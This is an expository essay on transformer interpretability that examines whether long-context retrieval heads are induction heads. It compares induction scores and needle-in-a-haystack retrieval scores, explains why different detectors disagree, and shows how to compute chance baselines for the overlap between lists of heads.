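# Are long-context retrieval heads induction heads operating at long range?

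## Induction heads, retrieval heads and three ways they could be the same

Induction heads and retrieval heads are two kinds of attention head, the part of a transformer language model that carries information from one place in a text to another. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If the current token has occurred before, the head attends to the token that followed it then and raises that token's probability. A retrieval head copies a requested fact from a long text into the model's answer. Since both copy from earlier text, a retrieval head may be an induction head whose earlier match is far away. In published work, some engineers identify "retrieval heads" by running a test for induction, while other researchers hold that the two are different. They disagree partly because "same" can mean at least three things here.

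### Moving information between tokens

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of numbers for each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer reads from it and adds a result back. Each attention head reads from and writes to only a small subspace of this wide vector, so a position can store information about other tokens alongside the identity of its own token.

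A head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$ from the residual vector $x_i$ at each position. The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ sets how strongly position $i$ attends to an earlier position $j$. A softmax turns these scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one, and the head adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the residual stream at $i$. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, while values and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what it writes to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts are separable. Two heads can therefore copy in exactly the same way but use different criteria to choose which position to copy from.

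### The induction circuit, layer by layer

Suppose a text contains the token A, then B, then other tokens, then A again. When the model predicts what follows the second A, an induction head at that position should attend to B. A single layer of ordinary attention cannot do this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that an attention score depends only on the two positions it connects, and B's encoding before any attention layer does not show that A came before it.

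Two layers are enough for a model to predict B after the second A in a sequence of the form A B ... A. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before. At B's position, it reads the identity of A and writes it into a separate subspace, so the residual stream there carries both "B" and "preceded by A". In the later layer, the induction head builds its query at the second A from the current token's identity, and its keys from the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to. The key at B's position therefore encodes A and matches the query, so the head attends to that position. B's own identity plays almost no part in this match. The value at that position encodes B, so the head copies B by raising its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

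Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition when a later head's keys depend on an earlier head's output. When the earlier head is a previous-token head, the dependence is previous-token composition, and the two heads together form the induction circuit. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) call the whole pair an "induction head" in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, but here the term means only the later head.

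The evidence for this account is very good in small models. Muşat and colleagues trained a two-layer model with one attention head per layer to recall the label paired with an item, then worked out the mechanism from its weights. The first layer attends to the previous position, the second matches against the information the first has retrieved, and the output layer produces the token. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment printed with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, reports a more direct check on other two-layer models. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the preceding position recovered 99% of the loss difference that removing the head would cause. For the induction head, an idealised pattern that attends to exact one-token matches, or to the first token of the text when there are none, recovered about 65%. Allowing two-token matches as well,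 so that A B C … A B leads to C, recovered another 10%. The idealised description is therefore nearly complete for the previous-token head but not for the induction head. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and with feed-forward blocks, called MLPs, between them.

### A definition by behaviour

Weights are hard to read in large models, so Olsson and colleagues switched to a behavioural definition. They show the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and call a head an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random because on ordinary prose a head might attend to any earlier word that would plausibly fit next, and so look like an induction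 head without having matched anything. A head's induction score is the average attention it gives to the correct earlier token on such a sequence. Scores form a continuum, so counting induction heads requires choosing a cutoff.

Copying alone would be a poor criterion for identifying induction heads. Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model to be copying heads, even though an ordinary one-layer model has no induction heads.

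Alongside the strict definition, Olsson and colleagues proposed a looser one that includes heads that complete A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* and B\* merely resemble A and B in some internal representation. They hypothesized that such circuits account for most in-context learning in large models, meaning the improvement in prediction as a text goes on. They had causal evidence for this in small models and mostly correlational evidence in large ones. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found one head that attends to the word that should come next in a parallel sentence in another language. Another works on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the digit depends on the categories of the two words, and places about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also pass the random-token test, with prefix-matching scores of 0.85 and 0.94, compared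 with 0.75 for the head chosen to illustrate plain copying. A high induction score therefore doesn't guarantee that a head works by literal matching on real text.

### Where retrieval heads came from

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "retrieval head" in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They began with the needle test, in which a model must answer a question about a short fact (the needle) placed somewhere in a long, unrelated text (the haystack). They wanted to know what attention does when the model finds the needle and when it misses.

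"Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality" bases its hypothesis on two earlier mechanisms, CopyNet and the induction head. It describes CopyNet, a 2016 design from the era of recurrent networks, as a single layer with a single attention head that copies input tokens to the output. It reasons that if induction heads account for in-context learning, other heads might account for information retrieval by running a "conditional copy-paste algorithm".

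One needle was a sentence recommending that visitors to San Francisco "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park" when the sun is out, and the haystacks ran from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. A head's retrieval score is, roughly, the share of needle tokens for which the head's most-attended position lies in the needle and holds the token the model is generating. A head counts as a retrieval head if its average score is above 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads in the models examined met this threshold.

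The term "retrieval head" thus derives partly from work on induction heads, but Wu and colleagues distinguish the two. They write that induction heads search for repeated patterns, which is somewhat similar, but that retrieval heads redirect information according to the context and do not infer programs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) discussed the relation at more length in a revised version, published under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They call the two kinds of head "closely connected", since both lines of work start from copy-paste behaviour, but deny that theirs is a "rediscovery". The first difference they give is that Olsson and colleagues focused on models below one billion parameters, while they focused on models of 7 to 34 billion. The second is that the earlier work was about in-context learning, while theirs concerns long-context factuality, question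 answering and chain-of-thought reasoning, mostly without examples in the prompt.

These are weak grounds for distinguishing the heads, though Wu and colleagues may still be right that they differ. The claim about scale is inaccurate, because Olsson and colleagues analysed models with up to 13 billion parameters and found the translation and pattern-matching heads in the largest. They did not, however, ablate heads at that size (switch them off to see what the model can no longer do). The difference in capability reflects what each team chose to study. The strict definition of an induction head doesn't include inferring programs. The name alludes to inductive reasoning (B followed A before, so B will probably follow A again), and the random-token test requires only literal copying.

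### One name, several usages

*RazorAttention* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) saves memory by keeping all past keys and values for "retrieval heads" and discarding most of them for other heads. In models that use rotary position embedding (RoPE, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys), it identifies retrieval heads by repeating 2,500 random tokens four times and measuring attention, without a needle or a question. It selects the top 14% of heads by induction score, plus the top 1% of echo heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Most retrieval heads in this sense are therefore induction heads by definition.

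*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) takes the opposite view, calling induction heads and retrieval heads "related but distinct". In Bayram's account, an induction head relies on local repetition of tokens to predict the next one. A retrieval head copies a span that the question requires from far away, and is identified by its attention to a known target. Bayram does not claim that the heads in the study are induction heads, and adds that "the two need not coincide". This distinction rests on definitions rather than a result, and different definitions can still pick out the same heads.

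In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) selected 16 "reader heads" from all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, which each read from an earlier occurrence of the current token. Copying whatever followed that occurrence predicts the model's next token better than any rule Oskin built without attention. He identifies these heads with the retrieval heads of Wu and colleagues. Their behavior sounds a lot like induction, but Oskin calls them copy heads and counts induction as a separate operation. The heads also do more than match the last few tokens, since a text-only rule that picks the earlier occurrence with the longest matching run of preceding tokens agrees with their choice only about half the time.

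The term "retrieval head" has also widened to include heads that need not copy any token. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that the original score catches only strict copy-paste and may miss heads that retrieve by meaning. It instead selects heads by how strongly they attend from the question to the relevant passage.

Several of these descriptions have an off-by-one problem. If the current token is B and the next will be C, an induction head attends to the earlier C, and an echo head attends to the earlier B. *DySCO* (2026), a paper on a decoding method, describes a retrieval head as one that attends, while the model generates a token, to a prior occurrence of that same token. The token being generated is still the next token, so an induction head on repeated text fits this description. But the accompanying formula indexes the attention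 by the token's own position. Read literally, it describes an echo head. Tang and colleagues' written definition of the induction token is also off by one position, though their drawing is correct. Olsson and colleagues corrected their wording of prefix matching six months after publication. Establishing that two papers agree therefore requires checking which position the query occupies in each.

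### Same heads, same rule, same circuit

The title question splits into three claims, each with its own evidence.

*Same heads* is the claim that the test on repeated random tokens and the needle test pick the same set of heads in a given model. It predicts that rankings of all heads by induction score and by retrieval score will largely agree at the top. We shouldn't expect perfect agreement, because even two detectors for retrieval heads can pick different sets. Bayram compared a quick attention-based detector with a stricter copying score and found that, of all the heads chosen by either detector, both chose only 22% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2-7B. The tests may also select different numbers of heads. If one keeps 15% of heads and another 5%, the sets can't match exactly, even if the larger contains every head in the smaller.

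*Same rule* is the claim that, during retrieval, a retrieval head attends to the token that followed an earlier match of the current token. If so, the head should find the next needle token only when the model has just produced the word before it. In the Dolores Park example, once the answer has reached "eat a", the strict rule favors "sandwich" no more than any other word that follows an "a" in the haystack. At the start of the answer, the current token may be a colon, which the needle does not contain. To find the needle in these cases, the head needs a longer match, a looser match of the A\* kind, or some other information from the question.

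*Same circuit* means that a previous-token head supplies the information a retrieval head matches against. If this is true, disabling previous-token heads, or blocking their path into a retrieval head's keys, should shift that head's attention away from the needle, just as it would disrupt an induction head's attention on repeated tokens.

The same head could pass both the induction test and the retrieval test by using a different operation for each. The translation head does literal prefix matching on random tokens and something closer to matching by meaning on sentences. Most heads also seem to mix operations. In Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, the most frequent operation accounted for only 23% of the median head's attention, excluding the attention that goes by default to tokens such as the first one when nothing else is relevant.

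Different heads can also apply the same rule at different ranges. Some of the models that Olsson and colleagues studied contain heads that can attend only within a fixed local window. An induction head of that type would do well on a short repeated sequence but could never reach a needle 50,000 tokens back, where a head with full reach might apply the identical rule. Two separate sets of heads could even share a previous-token head, since a single first-layer head feeds several induction heads in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed.

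Real models can follow the rule without the circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous copies and retrieves their position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the result, so no previous-token head is needed. RoPE models cannot use this mechanism because they keep position out of the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that each key blends the current token's key with the preceding one's, $k_j = \sigma(\alpha)k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))k_{j-1}$, with $\alpha$ learned separately for each head. The blended key supplies the shift that a previous-token head would otherwise provide. One-layer models with this change showed the abrupt gain in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer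 models do not.

The circuit and the rule are not fully independent, because a head that uses only the induction circuit also follows the induction rule. Its keys encode only the preceding token, and its query encodes only the current token. In a large model, however, a head's keys can encode much more. A retrieval head might combine the previous-token signal with information about the topic of the question. Disabling previous-token heads would then damage retrieval even though the head's full rule is not induction.

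## What the two detection tests measure

Comparing induction heads with retrieval heads means comparing two lists of heads, each produced by a detection test. An ordinary induction head can pass both tests, but so can heads that work in other ways.

### The induction score

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write out the usual calculation in full. They give the model $N = 1{,}000$ common tokens, then the same tokens again in the same order. The first copy fills positions $1$ to $N$ and the second fills $N+1$ to $2N$. If $a_{i,j}$ is the attention a head pays from position $i$ to position $j$, its induction score is

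$$I = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{m=1}^{N-1} a_{N+m,\,m+1}$$

The token at position $N+m$ first appeared at position $m$, so the token that followed it is at position $m+1$. The sum leaves out the last token because it has no successor within the first copy. A head that always puts all its attention on position $m+1$ scores 1.

In this test, the model reads fixed text without generating any, and the score depends only on attention, so a head can score well even if its output doesn't raise the right token's probability. Olsson and colleagues check that separately with a copying test, but a ranking by induction score alone doesn't include that check. In a footnote, they say they forgot to put a start-of-text token in front of the sequences for the copying test. Without that token, some heads that match prefixes on real text get anomalously low scores.

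The length of the repeated sequence varies between studies. Some use only 50 tokens, Bajaj and colleagues use 1,000, and *RazorAttention* (Tang et al.) uses 2,500.

A high score doesn't show that a head follows the one-token rule. Deep into the second copy, the preceding tokens all match the first copy, so a head that needs five matching tokens to find the right place will score almost as well as a head that needs one. Olsson and colleagues say they often see heads like this, which match loosely over several preceding tokens. A head that always attended exactly $N-1$ places back would also score 1 without matching anything, because the right position is always at that distance. Rerunning the test with a different $N$ would identify such a head.

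Another experiment by Bajaj and colleagues gives the model only one token to match. They show it 500 common words in random order, repeat one word from the middle, and measure the probability the model gives each candidate for the next word, averaging over 5,000 shuffles. Most of the models they tried gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated one. But Llama-3.1-8B barely favored that word, and the base version of Mistral-7B gave the highest probability to the repeated word itself. The same Mistral model had the highest mean induction score in the study, so good performance on a long repeat doesn't guarantee induction from a single matching token.

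The mean scores are odd. They range from 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 for base Mistral-7B, with standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.14. A head that attends to the previous token should score close to zero under this formula, but with a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.06, almost no heads can score that low. Perhaps the averages reflect some rescaling. If so, the ranking of heads within a model could still be right, but the values would not be comparable with a cutoff from another study.

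### The retrieval score

Wu and colleagues let the model write its own answer, always taking the most probable next token. Let $w$ be the token the model is generating and $j$ the position to which a head attends most at that step. The head earns credit for $w$ if $j$ lies inside the needle and the token there is also $w$. If $k$ is the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens for which head $h$ earned credit, then

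$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head credited with nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. The ICLR version of the paper shortens the numerator to $|g_h|$, but the score is the same because that version defines $g_h$ to include only needle tokens.

Each model takes about 600 tests, which cover three combinations of question, needle and haystack at 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and 10 needle depths. A head's score is its average over all the tests. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero, and another 25% to 52% scored above zero but no higher than 0.1. The remaining 3% to 6% count as retrieval heads. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of all heads scored above 0.5, so most retrieval heads copy less than half of the needle on average.

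Later researchers have changed the protocol. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) ran the original script on contexts of at most 5,000 tokens. They say the script's creators recommend this setting because the scores settle quickly. They kept the 0.1 threshold for Llama-3.1 but lowered it to 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo-3 after pilot experiments. A head that scores 0.07 therefore counts as a retrieval head in their Qwen3 model but not in their Llama model.

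The two scores also treat the same attention pattern differently. Suppose a head puts 50% of its attention on the first token of the text by default and 45% on the correct token. That pattern contributes 0.45 to an induction score and nothing to a retrieval score, because the correct token is only in second place. Now suppose a head spreads its attention over thousands of positions, with 3% on the correct token and less on every other. It gets full credit for retrieval and almost none for induction. (Longer contexts therefore affect the two scores differently.)

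A head's retrieval score also depends on the rest of the model. If the model generates "Golden Gate Bridge" instead of the needle, no head's score rises, wherever it attended. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) therefore keep only trials in which the model's answer recovers more than half of the expected words, a filter they take from Wu and colleagues.

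### An induction head takes the needle test

The table shows when three imaginary heads get credit, to illustrate how an ordinary induction head would score. The needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", treated as six tokens, one per word. The example assumes that the model writes exactly those words and that the prompt ends in a colon that doesn't appear in the needle.

| Current token | Token to generate | One-token induction head, no repeats in the haystack | Same head, misled by "a" and "in" in the haystack | Head that always attends to "sandwich" |
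|---|---|---|---|---|
| : | eat | no | no | no |
| eat | a | yes | yes | no |
| a | sandwich | yes | no | yes |
| sandwich | in | yes | yes | no |
| in | Dolores | yes | no | no |
| Dolores | Park | yes | yes | no |
| **Score** | | **5/6 (0.83)** | **3/6 (0.50)** | **1/6 (0.17)** |

The induction head can't find "eat", because nothing in the needle matches the colon. Once another part of the model has produced "eat", the head can follow the needle word by word and scores 5/6. A real haystack contains many instances of "a" and "in", and if the head follows the wrong one of each, it still scores 3/6. A head that matches two tokens would do better, since "eat a" is much rarer than "a".

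Both scores are far above 0.1. If the denominator is the whole San Francisco sentence, about twenty words, and the model gives only the six-word answer, the scores would be 5/20 and 3/20, which are still above 0.1. So a head that passes the needle test may be an ordinary induction head that relied on another part of the model to produce the first word.

The credit rule also allows a head to earn credit without tracking its place in the sentence. The San Francisco sentence contains "in" twice, before the city and before the park. When the model generates the second "in", a head gets credit for attending to either one, since both are in the needle and are the right token.

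Only the first answer token distinguishes a simple induction head from a head that can find the needle by itself, and the retrieval score averages that token with all the others. Wu and colleagues report that some heads score on tokens throughout the sentence, and others only on phrases such as "in Dolores Park". They also report activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. It was 1 for 12 heads in Llama-2-7B-80K and 36 in Yi-6B-200K, but it would also be 1 for a head that copied only "Park" each time. Testing the induction rule would require separate results for the first answer token.

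### When the question repeats the needle

Even the first informative word of the answer may have a literal match. In Wu and colleagues' example, the question is about the best thing to do in San Francisco, the needle contains "is to eat", and the answer starts with "to eat". When the model has to produce "eat", the current token is "to", which also comes right before "eat" in the needle. A head that matches only one token would probably fail to distinguish the needle's "to" from the others in the haystack.

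An induction head can find the needle's next word much more easily if the model restates the question in the needle's words. If the answer begins "The best thing to do in San Francisco is to", its last few tokens match the needle exactly, and an induction head that matches several tokens can find "eat" without using the question's meaning. Earlier in the answer, the same head might copy "thing" or "Francisco" from the question instead of the needle, because the phrase appears in both, and the test would not count those copies. After "Francisco", however, the question has only a question mark, while the needle continues with "is to eat".

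The needle in Bayram's study has the same property. It reads "The secret passphrase is" followed by five random characters, and the question is "What is the secret passphrase?" A model that starts its answer with "The secret passphrase is" has repeated the exact words that precede the code in the needle. Because the characters are random, the model can't know the code from training, but it can still find it by literal matching.

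A needle test could avoid the problem by wording the question differently from the needle and forcing the model to start its answer with the requested fact. At the first token of the answer, induction would then have no earlier answer words to match. The question's wording matters too, because heads could have picked up information from the needle while the model was reading the question, and that information might still help.

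### A head that finds the answer by meaning

A high score on the needle test doesn't show that a head is an induction head, because a head that uses meaning can score just as well. For example, a head's query could encode the topic of the question and how much of the answer the model has already written, but not the identity of the current token. From the colon, this head would attend to "eat" because the recommendation starts there, and it would then move through the needle one word at a time. It would score 6/6, and Wu and colleagues would list it with the induction head that scores 5/6, although the two heads choose their positions by different rules.

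The cruder head in the last column of the table finds the most relevant word and keeps attending to it. It would pass with a score of 1/6 on the six-token needle, but would fail with 1/20 if the denominator were the whole sentence. So whether such a head counts as a retrieval head depends partly on how long the experimenter makes the needle.

Gema and colleagues object that the token-matching score measures where a head reads but not what it writes. They add that in a literal needle test the head usually writes what it reads, because the token it reads is the answer. This seems to give literal tests a little too much credit, since a head can attend to "Park" and write only that the answer is a place name, or that the sentence is nearly over, while the model may get the word "Park" from some other head. The retrieval score would be the same in each case. Induction scores also measure only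 attention, so neither test shows what a head on both lists writes.

### Do retrieval heads include anti-induction heads?

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) claims that the retrieval heads of Wu and colleagues "subsume" both induction heads and anti-induction heads. An anti-induction head outputs the token that came *before* an earlier occurrence of the current token, so given A B … B, it predicts A.

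The proposed circuit starts as induction does, with a previous-token head writing A's identity into the position of the first B. The anti-induction head then attends from the current B to the first B and copies out the stored A. Its attention pattern makes it an echo head, and only what it copies distinguishes it from echo heads that do something else.

Veitsman and colleagues proposed this anti-induction circuit by symmetry with induction. On strings of 10 to 50 characters, every Llama and Qwen model they tested was worse at naming the character to the left of a given one, which is the anti-induction task, than the character to its right. In their theory, the two directions are equally hard for a transformer trained from scratch. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on these tasks, the gap disappeared where the theory guarantees that a model can generalize to longer strings. They connect the gap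 in pretrained models to weaker anti-induction circuits.

The claim that retrieval heads subsume anti-induction heads does not hold under the strict formula. A head scores only when it attends to the same token that the model is generating. An anti-induction head attends to B while the model generates A, so it doesn't score unless A and B happen to be the same token. In the Dolores Park example, when the current token is "Dolores", the head attends to "Dolores" in the needle and promotes "in", but the correct next word is "Park".

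If the model had to recite the needle backwards, the anti-induction head would attend to "Park" and correctly promote "Dolores". The formula would still exclude the head, even though it was retrieving the needle, because the token at the attended position would be "Park".

The part of the claim about induction heads is more plausible, since the worked example shows how an induction head can pass the retrieval test. But "subsume" would mean that every induction head passes, and the definitions don't settle whether that is true. An induction head could fail because its attention window is too short to reach the needle, or because it attends most to the first token of the text.

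Veitsman and colleagues are much more cautious in their appendix. They note that their method differs from the needle test because their prompts contain worked examples, which the needle test usually lacks. They say that retrieval heads "should have a strong connection" with induction heads in forward copying and with anti-induction heads in reverse copying, but they leave measuring the correlation to future work. So no measurement supports "subsume", and for anti-induction heads the strict formula suggests the opposite.

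### When two retrieval detectors disagree

The overlap between induction and retrieval heads also depends on the retrieval detector, and Bayram used two. For the faster one, an argmax proxy, Bayram counted how often a head's most-attended position, measured where the answer begins, fell anywhere in the needle. That position doesn't have to hold the token that the model will generate. For the stricter one, a teacher-forced copy score, Bayram gave the model the correct answer and measured attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle.

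The overlaps given earlier, 22% for Qwen2.5-7B and 47% for OLMo-2-7B, are values of the Jaccard index, $J = |A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$, which is lower than the share of each list that also appears on the other. When both lists have the same length, that share is $2J/(1+J)$, or 36% for Qwen and 64% for OLMo-2. Both shares are well above chance. Bayram's detector picked 59 of Qwen's 784 heads, and two random lists of that length would share only four or five heads on average, or about 8% of each list.

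Still, in Qwen nearly two-thirds of the heads on one list are missing from the other. In a separate run, the Jaccard index was even lower for Qwen, at 0.14, and was 0.36 for Mistral-7B. Comparing the scores of all heads instead of just the top ones doesn't resolve the disagreement. In OLMo-2 the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.54. In Qwen a rank correlation means little because 86% of the heads score exactly zero.

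The two detectors probably disagree mainly because they measure different things, not because of random error. When Bayram repeated the argmax test on OLMo-2 at a different numerical precision, 86 of the 91 heads chosen in either run were chosen in both. The original retrieval score is also stable. Wu and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 between a model's scores and those of models derived from it by further training, including one whose context had been extended to 80,000 tokens. The two studies used different models and measures, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that each detector gives repeatable results.

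Detectors that don't rely on copying choose different heads again. Gema and colleagues score each head by how much its output from the needle raises the logit of the correct answer token, compared with its output from the rest of the text. They used questions that require understanding the needle rather than repeating a word from it. Switching off the top 50 heads by their score cut Qwen3-8B's ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.401 to 0.000 on such questions. Switching off the top 50 by the token-matching score left it at 0.292, or at 0.337 when they calculated that score on the same kind of question, so the lists can't be the same. The detector in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* doesn't require copying either.

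This makes a low overlap with induction heads hard to interpret. In Qwen, the copy-score list shares only 36% of its heads with the argmax list, although both tests are meant to detect retrieval heads. If a list of induction heads of the same length also shared 36% of its heads with the argmax list, that wouldn't show that most retrieval heads are something other than induction heads. An overlap with induction heads counts as low only if it is clearly below the overlap between two retrieval detectors in the same model.

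A high overlap is better evidence, but it may hold for only one detector. There is reason to expect this with Bayram's pair, because the argmax proxy covers the start of the answer, where an induction head has the least to match, while the copy score also covers later answer tokens, where the preceding one is already in place and simple induction can work. Induction heads should therefore appear more often on the copy-score list, even if the model's heads behave the same way in both tests. A fair comparison would use lists of equal length, at least two retrieval detectors and a chance baseline, and would report the first answer token separately.

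## Observed overlap in heads, layers and training

The overlap could be measured directly by running the induction test and the needle test on the same model and comparing the two lists of heads. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, although code for both tests is public. The existing evidence is less direct. It consists of a list of needle-test heads with no corresponding list of induction heads, comparisons of induction heads with other kinds of head, rough layer positions, and a few studies that follow one kind of head through training.

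### One list without the other

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) chose InternLM2-20B as one of their models because it does very well on the needle-in-a-haystack test, which they describe as mirroring what induction heads do. But they identified heads only by prefix matching, so they assumed this resemblance without testing it.

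*Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the eight heads that score highest on the needle test in two models. The table sorts them by layer, and 15-30 means layer 15, head 30.

| Model | Top eight needle-test heads |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5-8, 8-1, 15-30, 16-1, 16-20, 16-23, 24-27, 27-7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 12-6, 12-7, 18-0, 18-1, 18-2, 18-3, 28-0, 30-8 |

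A matching list of induction heads seems to be missing for both models. Bajaj and colleagues calculated induction scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but show them as a heat map, from which the top eight heads can't be read reliably. Their Mistral model is version 0.1, while the needle list is for version 0.2. The difference matters because, according to Wu and colleagues, version 0.1 restricts attention to a sliding window and can't pass the needle test, whereas version 0.2 has full attention and can.

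Even if two top-eight lists were perfectly comparable, they could show overlap more convincingly than they could rule it out. Two shared heads would be striking, because both models have 1,024 heads and two random lists of eight would share one head only about 6% of the time and two about once in 700 tries. But finding no shared heads would mean little. Bayram found 47 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and the strongest induction heads could all be among the 39 outside the top eight.

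Induction heads and retrieval heads are similar in number, but that doesn't show that they are the same heads. Crosbie and Shutova report that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or about 31, have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more, with some as high as 0.98. Bayram reports 47 retrieval heads in the slightly later Llama-3.1. If all 31 were among the 47, the Jaccard index would be 0.66. If the two lists were unrelated, they would share one or two heads and the index would be about 0.02. Both counts also depend on where the researchers put their cutoffs.

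Bajaj and colleagues report oddly high mean induction scores, which can't help with counting induction heads. They don't say what they average over, but their remark that most heads have similar scores suggests they include all heads. If so, their mean of 0.34 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B is hard to reconcile with the 3% figure. Even if 3% of heads scored a perfect 1 and every other head scored just below 0.3, the mean would be only 0.32. The two teams used different versions of Llama and different repeated sequences, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the conflict.

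### How much overlap would chance produce?

Suppose that each test picks 51 heads out of 1,024, or about 5%. Two unrelated lists would still have some heads in common. With lists of length $a$ and $b$ in a model with $N$ heads, the expected number of shared heads is

$$E = \frac{ab}{N} = \frac{51 \times 51}{1024} \approx 2.5$$

which corresponds to a Jaccard index near 0.026. The number varies from one random pair to the next, but only about 1% of pairs would share seven heads or more. Seven shared heads would therefore be good evidence that the lists are related. It would be terrible evidence that they are the same, since 44 of the 51 heads on each list would be missing from the other.

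This baseline is too easy to beat if both kinds of head tend to occur in the same layers. Imagine that both lists fall entirely within the same eight of 32 layers. Those layers contain 256 heads, so random picks from them would share about ten heads, four times as many as before, without any connection between the tests beyond depth. A stricter baseline keeps the number of heads that each list has in each layer and shuffles only which heads they are. If the lists have $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ heads in layer $\ell$, which has $n_\ell$ heads in all, the expected overlap becomes

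$$E = \sum_\ell \frac{a_\ell b_\ell}{n_\ell}$$

Matching by layer can greatly change the estimate of how much overlap would occur by chance. In the Mistral list, four of the eight heads are in layer 18. If a top-eight induction list also had four heads in that layer, there would be a 43% chance of at least one match there. Calculated without matching by layer, the chance of a match would be only 6%.

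Bayram used this kind of shuffle to test a different question, whether retrieval heads have larger query weights than other heads. In Llama-2-7B, an ordinary t-test that treated all 1,024 heads as independent gave $p = 7 \times 10^{-6}$. When Bayram shuffled the labels within each layer 10,000 times and compared the real difference with the shuffled ones, $p$ rose to 0.43. The apparent effect could easily have come from which layers the retrieval heads were in.

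Matching by layer may still not be strict enough. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share keys and values. Mistral-7B has four heads per group. Heads 0 to 3 of layer 18 form one group, and all four are on the needle list. If one of them were an induction head, the others would be more likely than usual to be induction heads too, because they match against the same keys. Four matches in that group would therefore be weaker evidence of overlap than four independent matches.

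Bayram checked whether this sharing inflates the number of retrieval heads and concluded that it doesn't, since fewer than 4% of the groups containing a retrieval head consist entirely of them. But the same figures suggest some clustering. Groups with at least one retrieval head have an average of 1.5 in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.1 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about 1.1 and 1.2 if the heads were scattered at random. Some of this clustering may just reflect how retrieval heads are distributed across layers. A careful comparison could shuffle whole groups within a layer instead of single heads.

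### Lists can differ while scores agree

Nobody has published these calculations for retrieval heads and induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt (2025) made a closely related comparison in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, between induction heads and function-vector heads. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model prompts with ten worked examples of a task and recorded each head's average output. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the recorded average for one head at a time. A head has a high function-vector score if inserting its average output makes the correct answer more likely.

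Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by each score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was on both lists. In the other five, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. They conclude that the two kinds of head are mostly distinct.

An overlap of zero rules out identical lists, but it can't show that the two kinds of head are unrelated, because chance would usually produce it too. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, and two random lists of 20 would share none about two-thirds of the time. In the smallest model, which has 48 heads, each list has only one head.

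Function-vector heads and induction heads are related. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction scores in most models, and induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. This is compatible with little overlap between the top 2% of each ranking because the cutoff is so strict. In a large model with 1,024 heads, a head at the 92nd percentile outranks more than 900 others but is only about 80th, well outside the top 20.

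Retrieval heads could easily show the same pattern. If they did, a researcher who compared short lists of top-scoring heads would report that retrieval heads aren't induction heads, while one who compared scores would report that the two are closely linked. Both would be right, so it makes sense to report the overlap at several cutoffs, along with each list's typical percentile on the other score. A correlation over all heads is less useful. Yin and Steinhardt avoid relying on one because so many heads score low on both measures, and the problem would be worse for retrieval, where roughly half or more of all heads score exactly zero.

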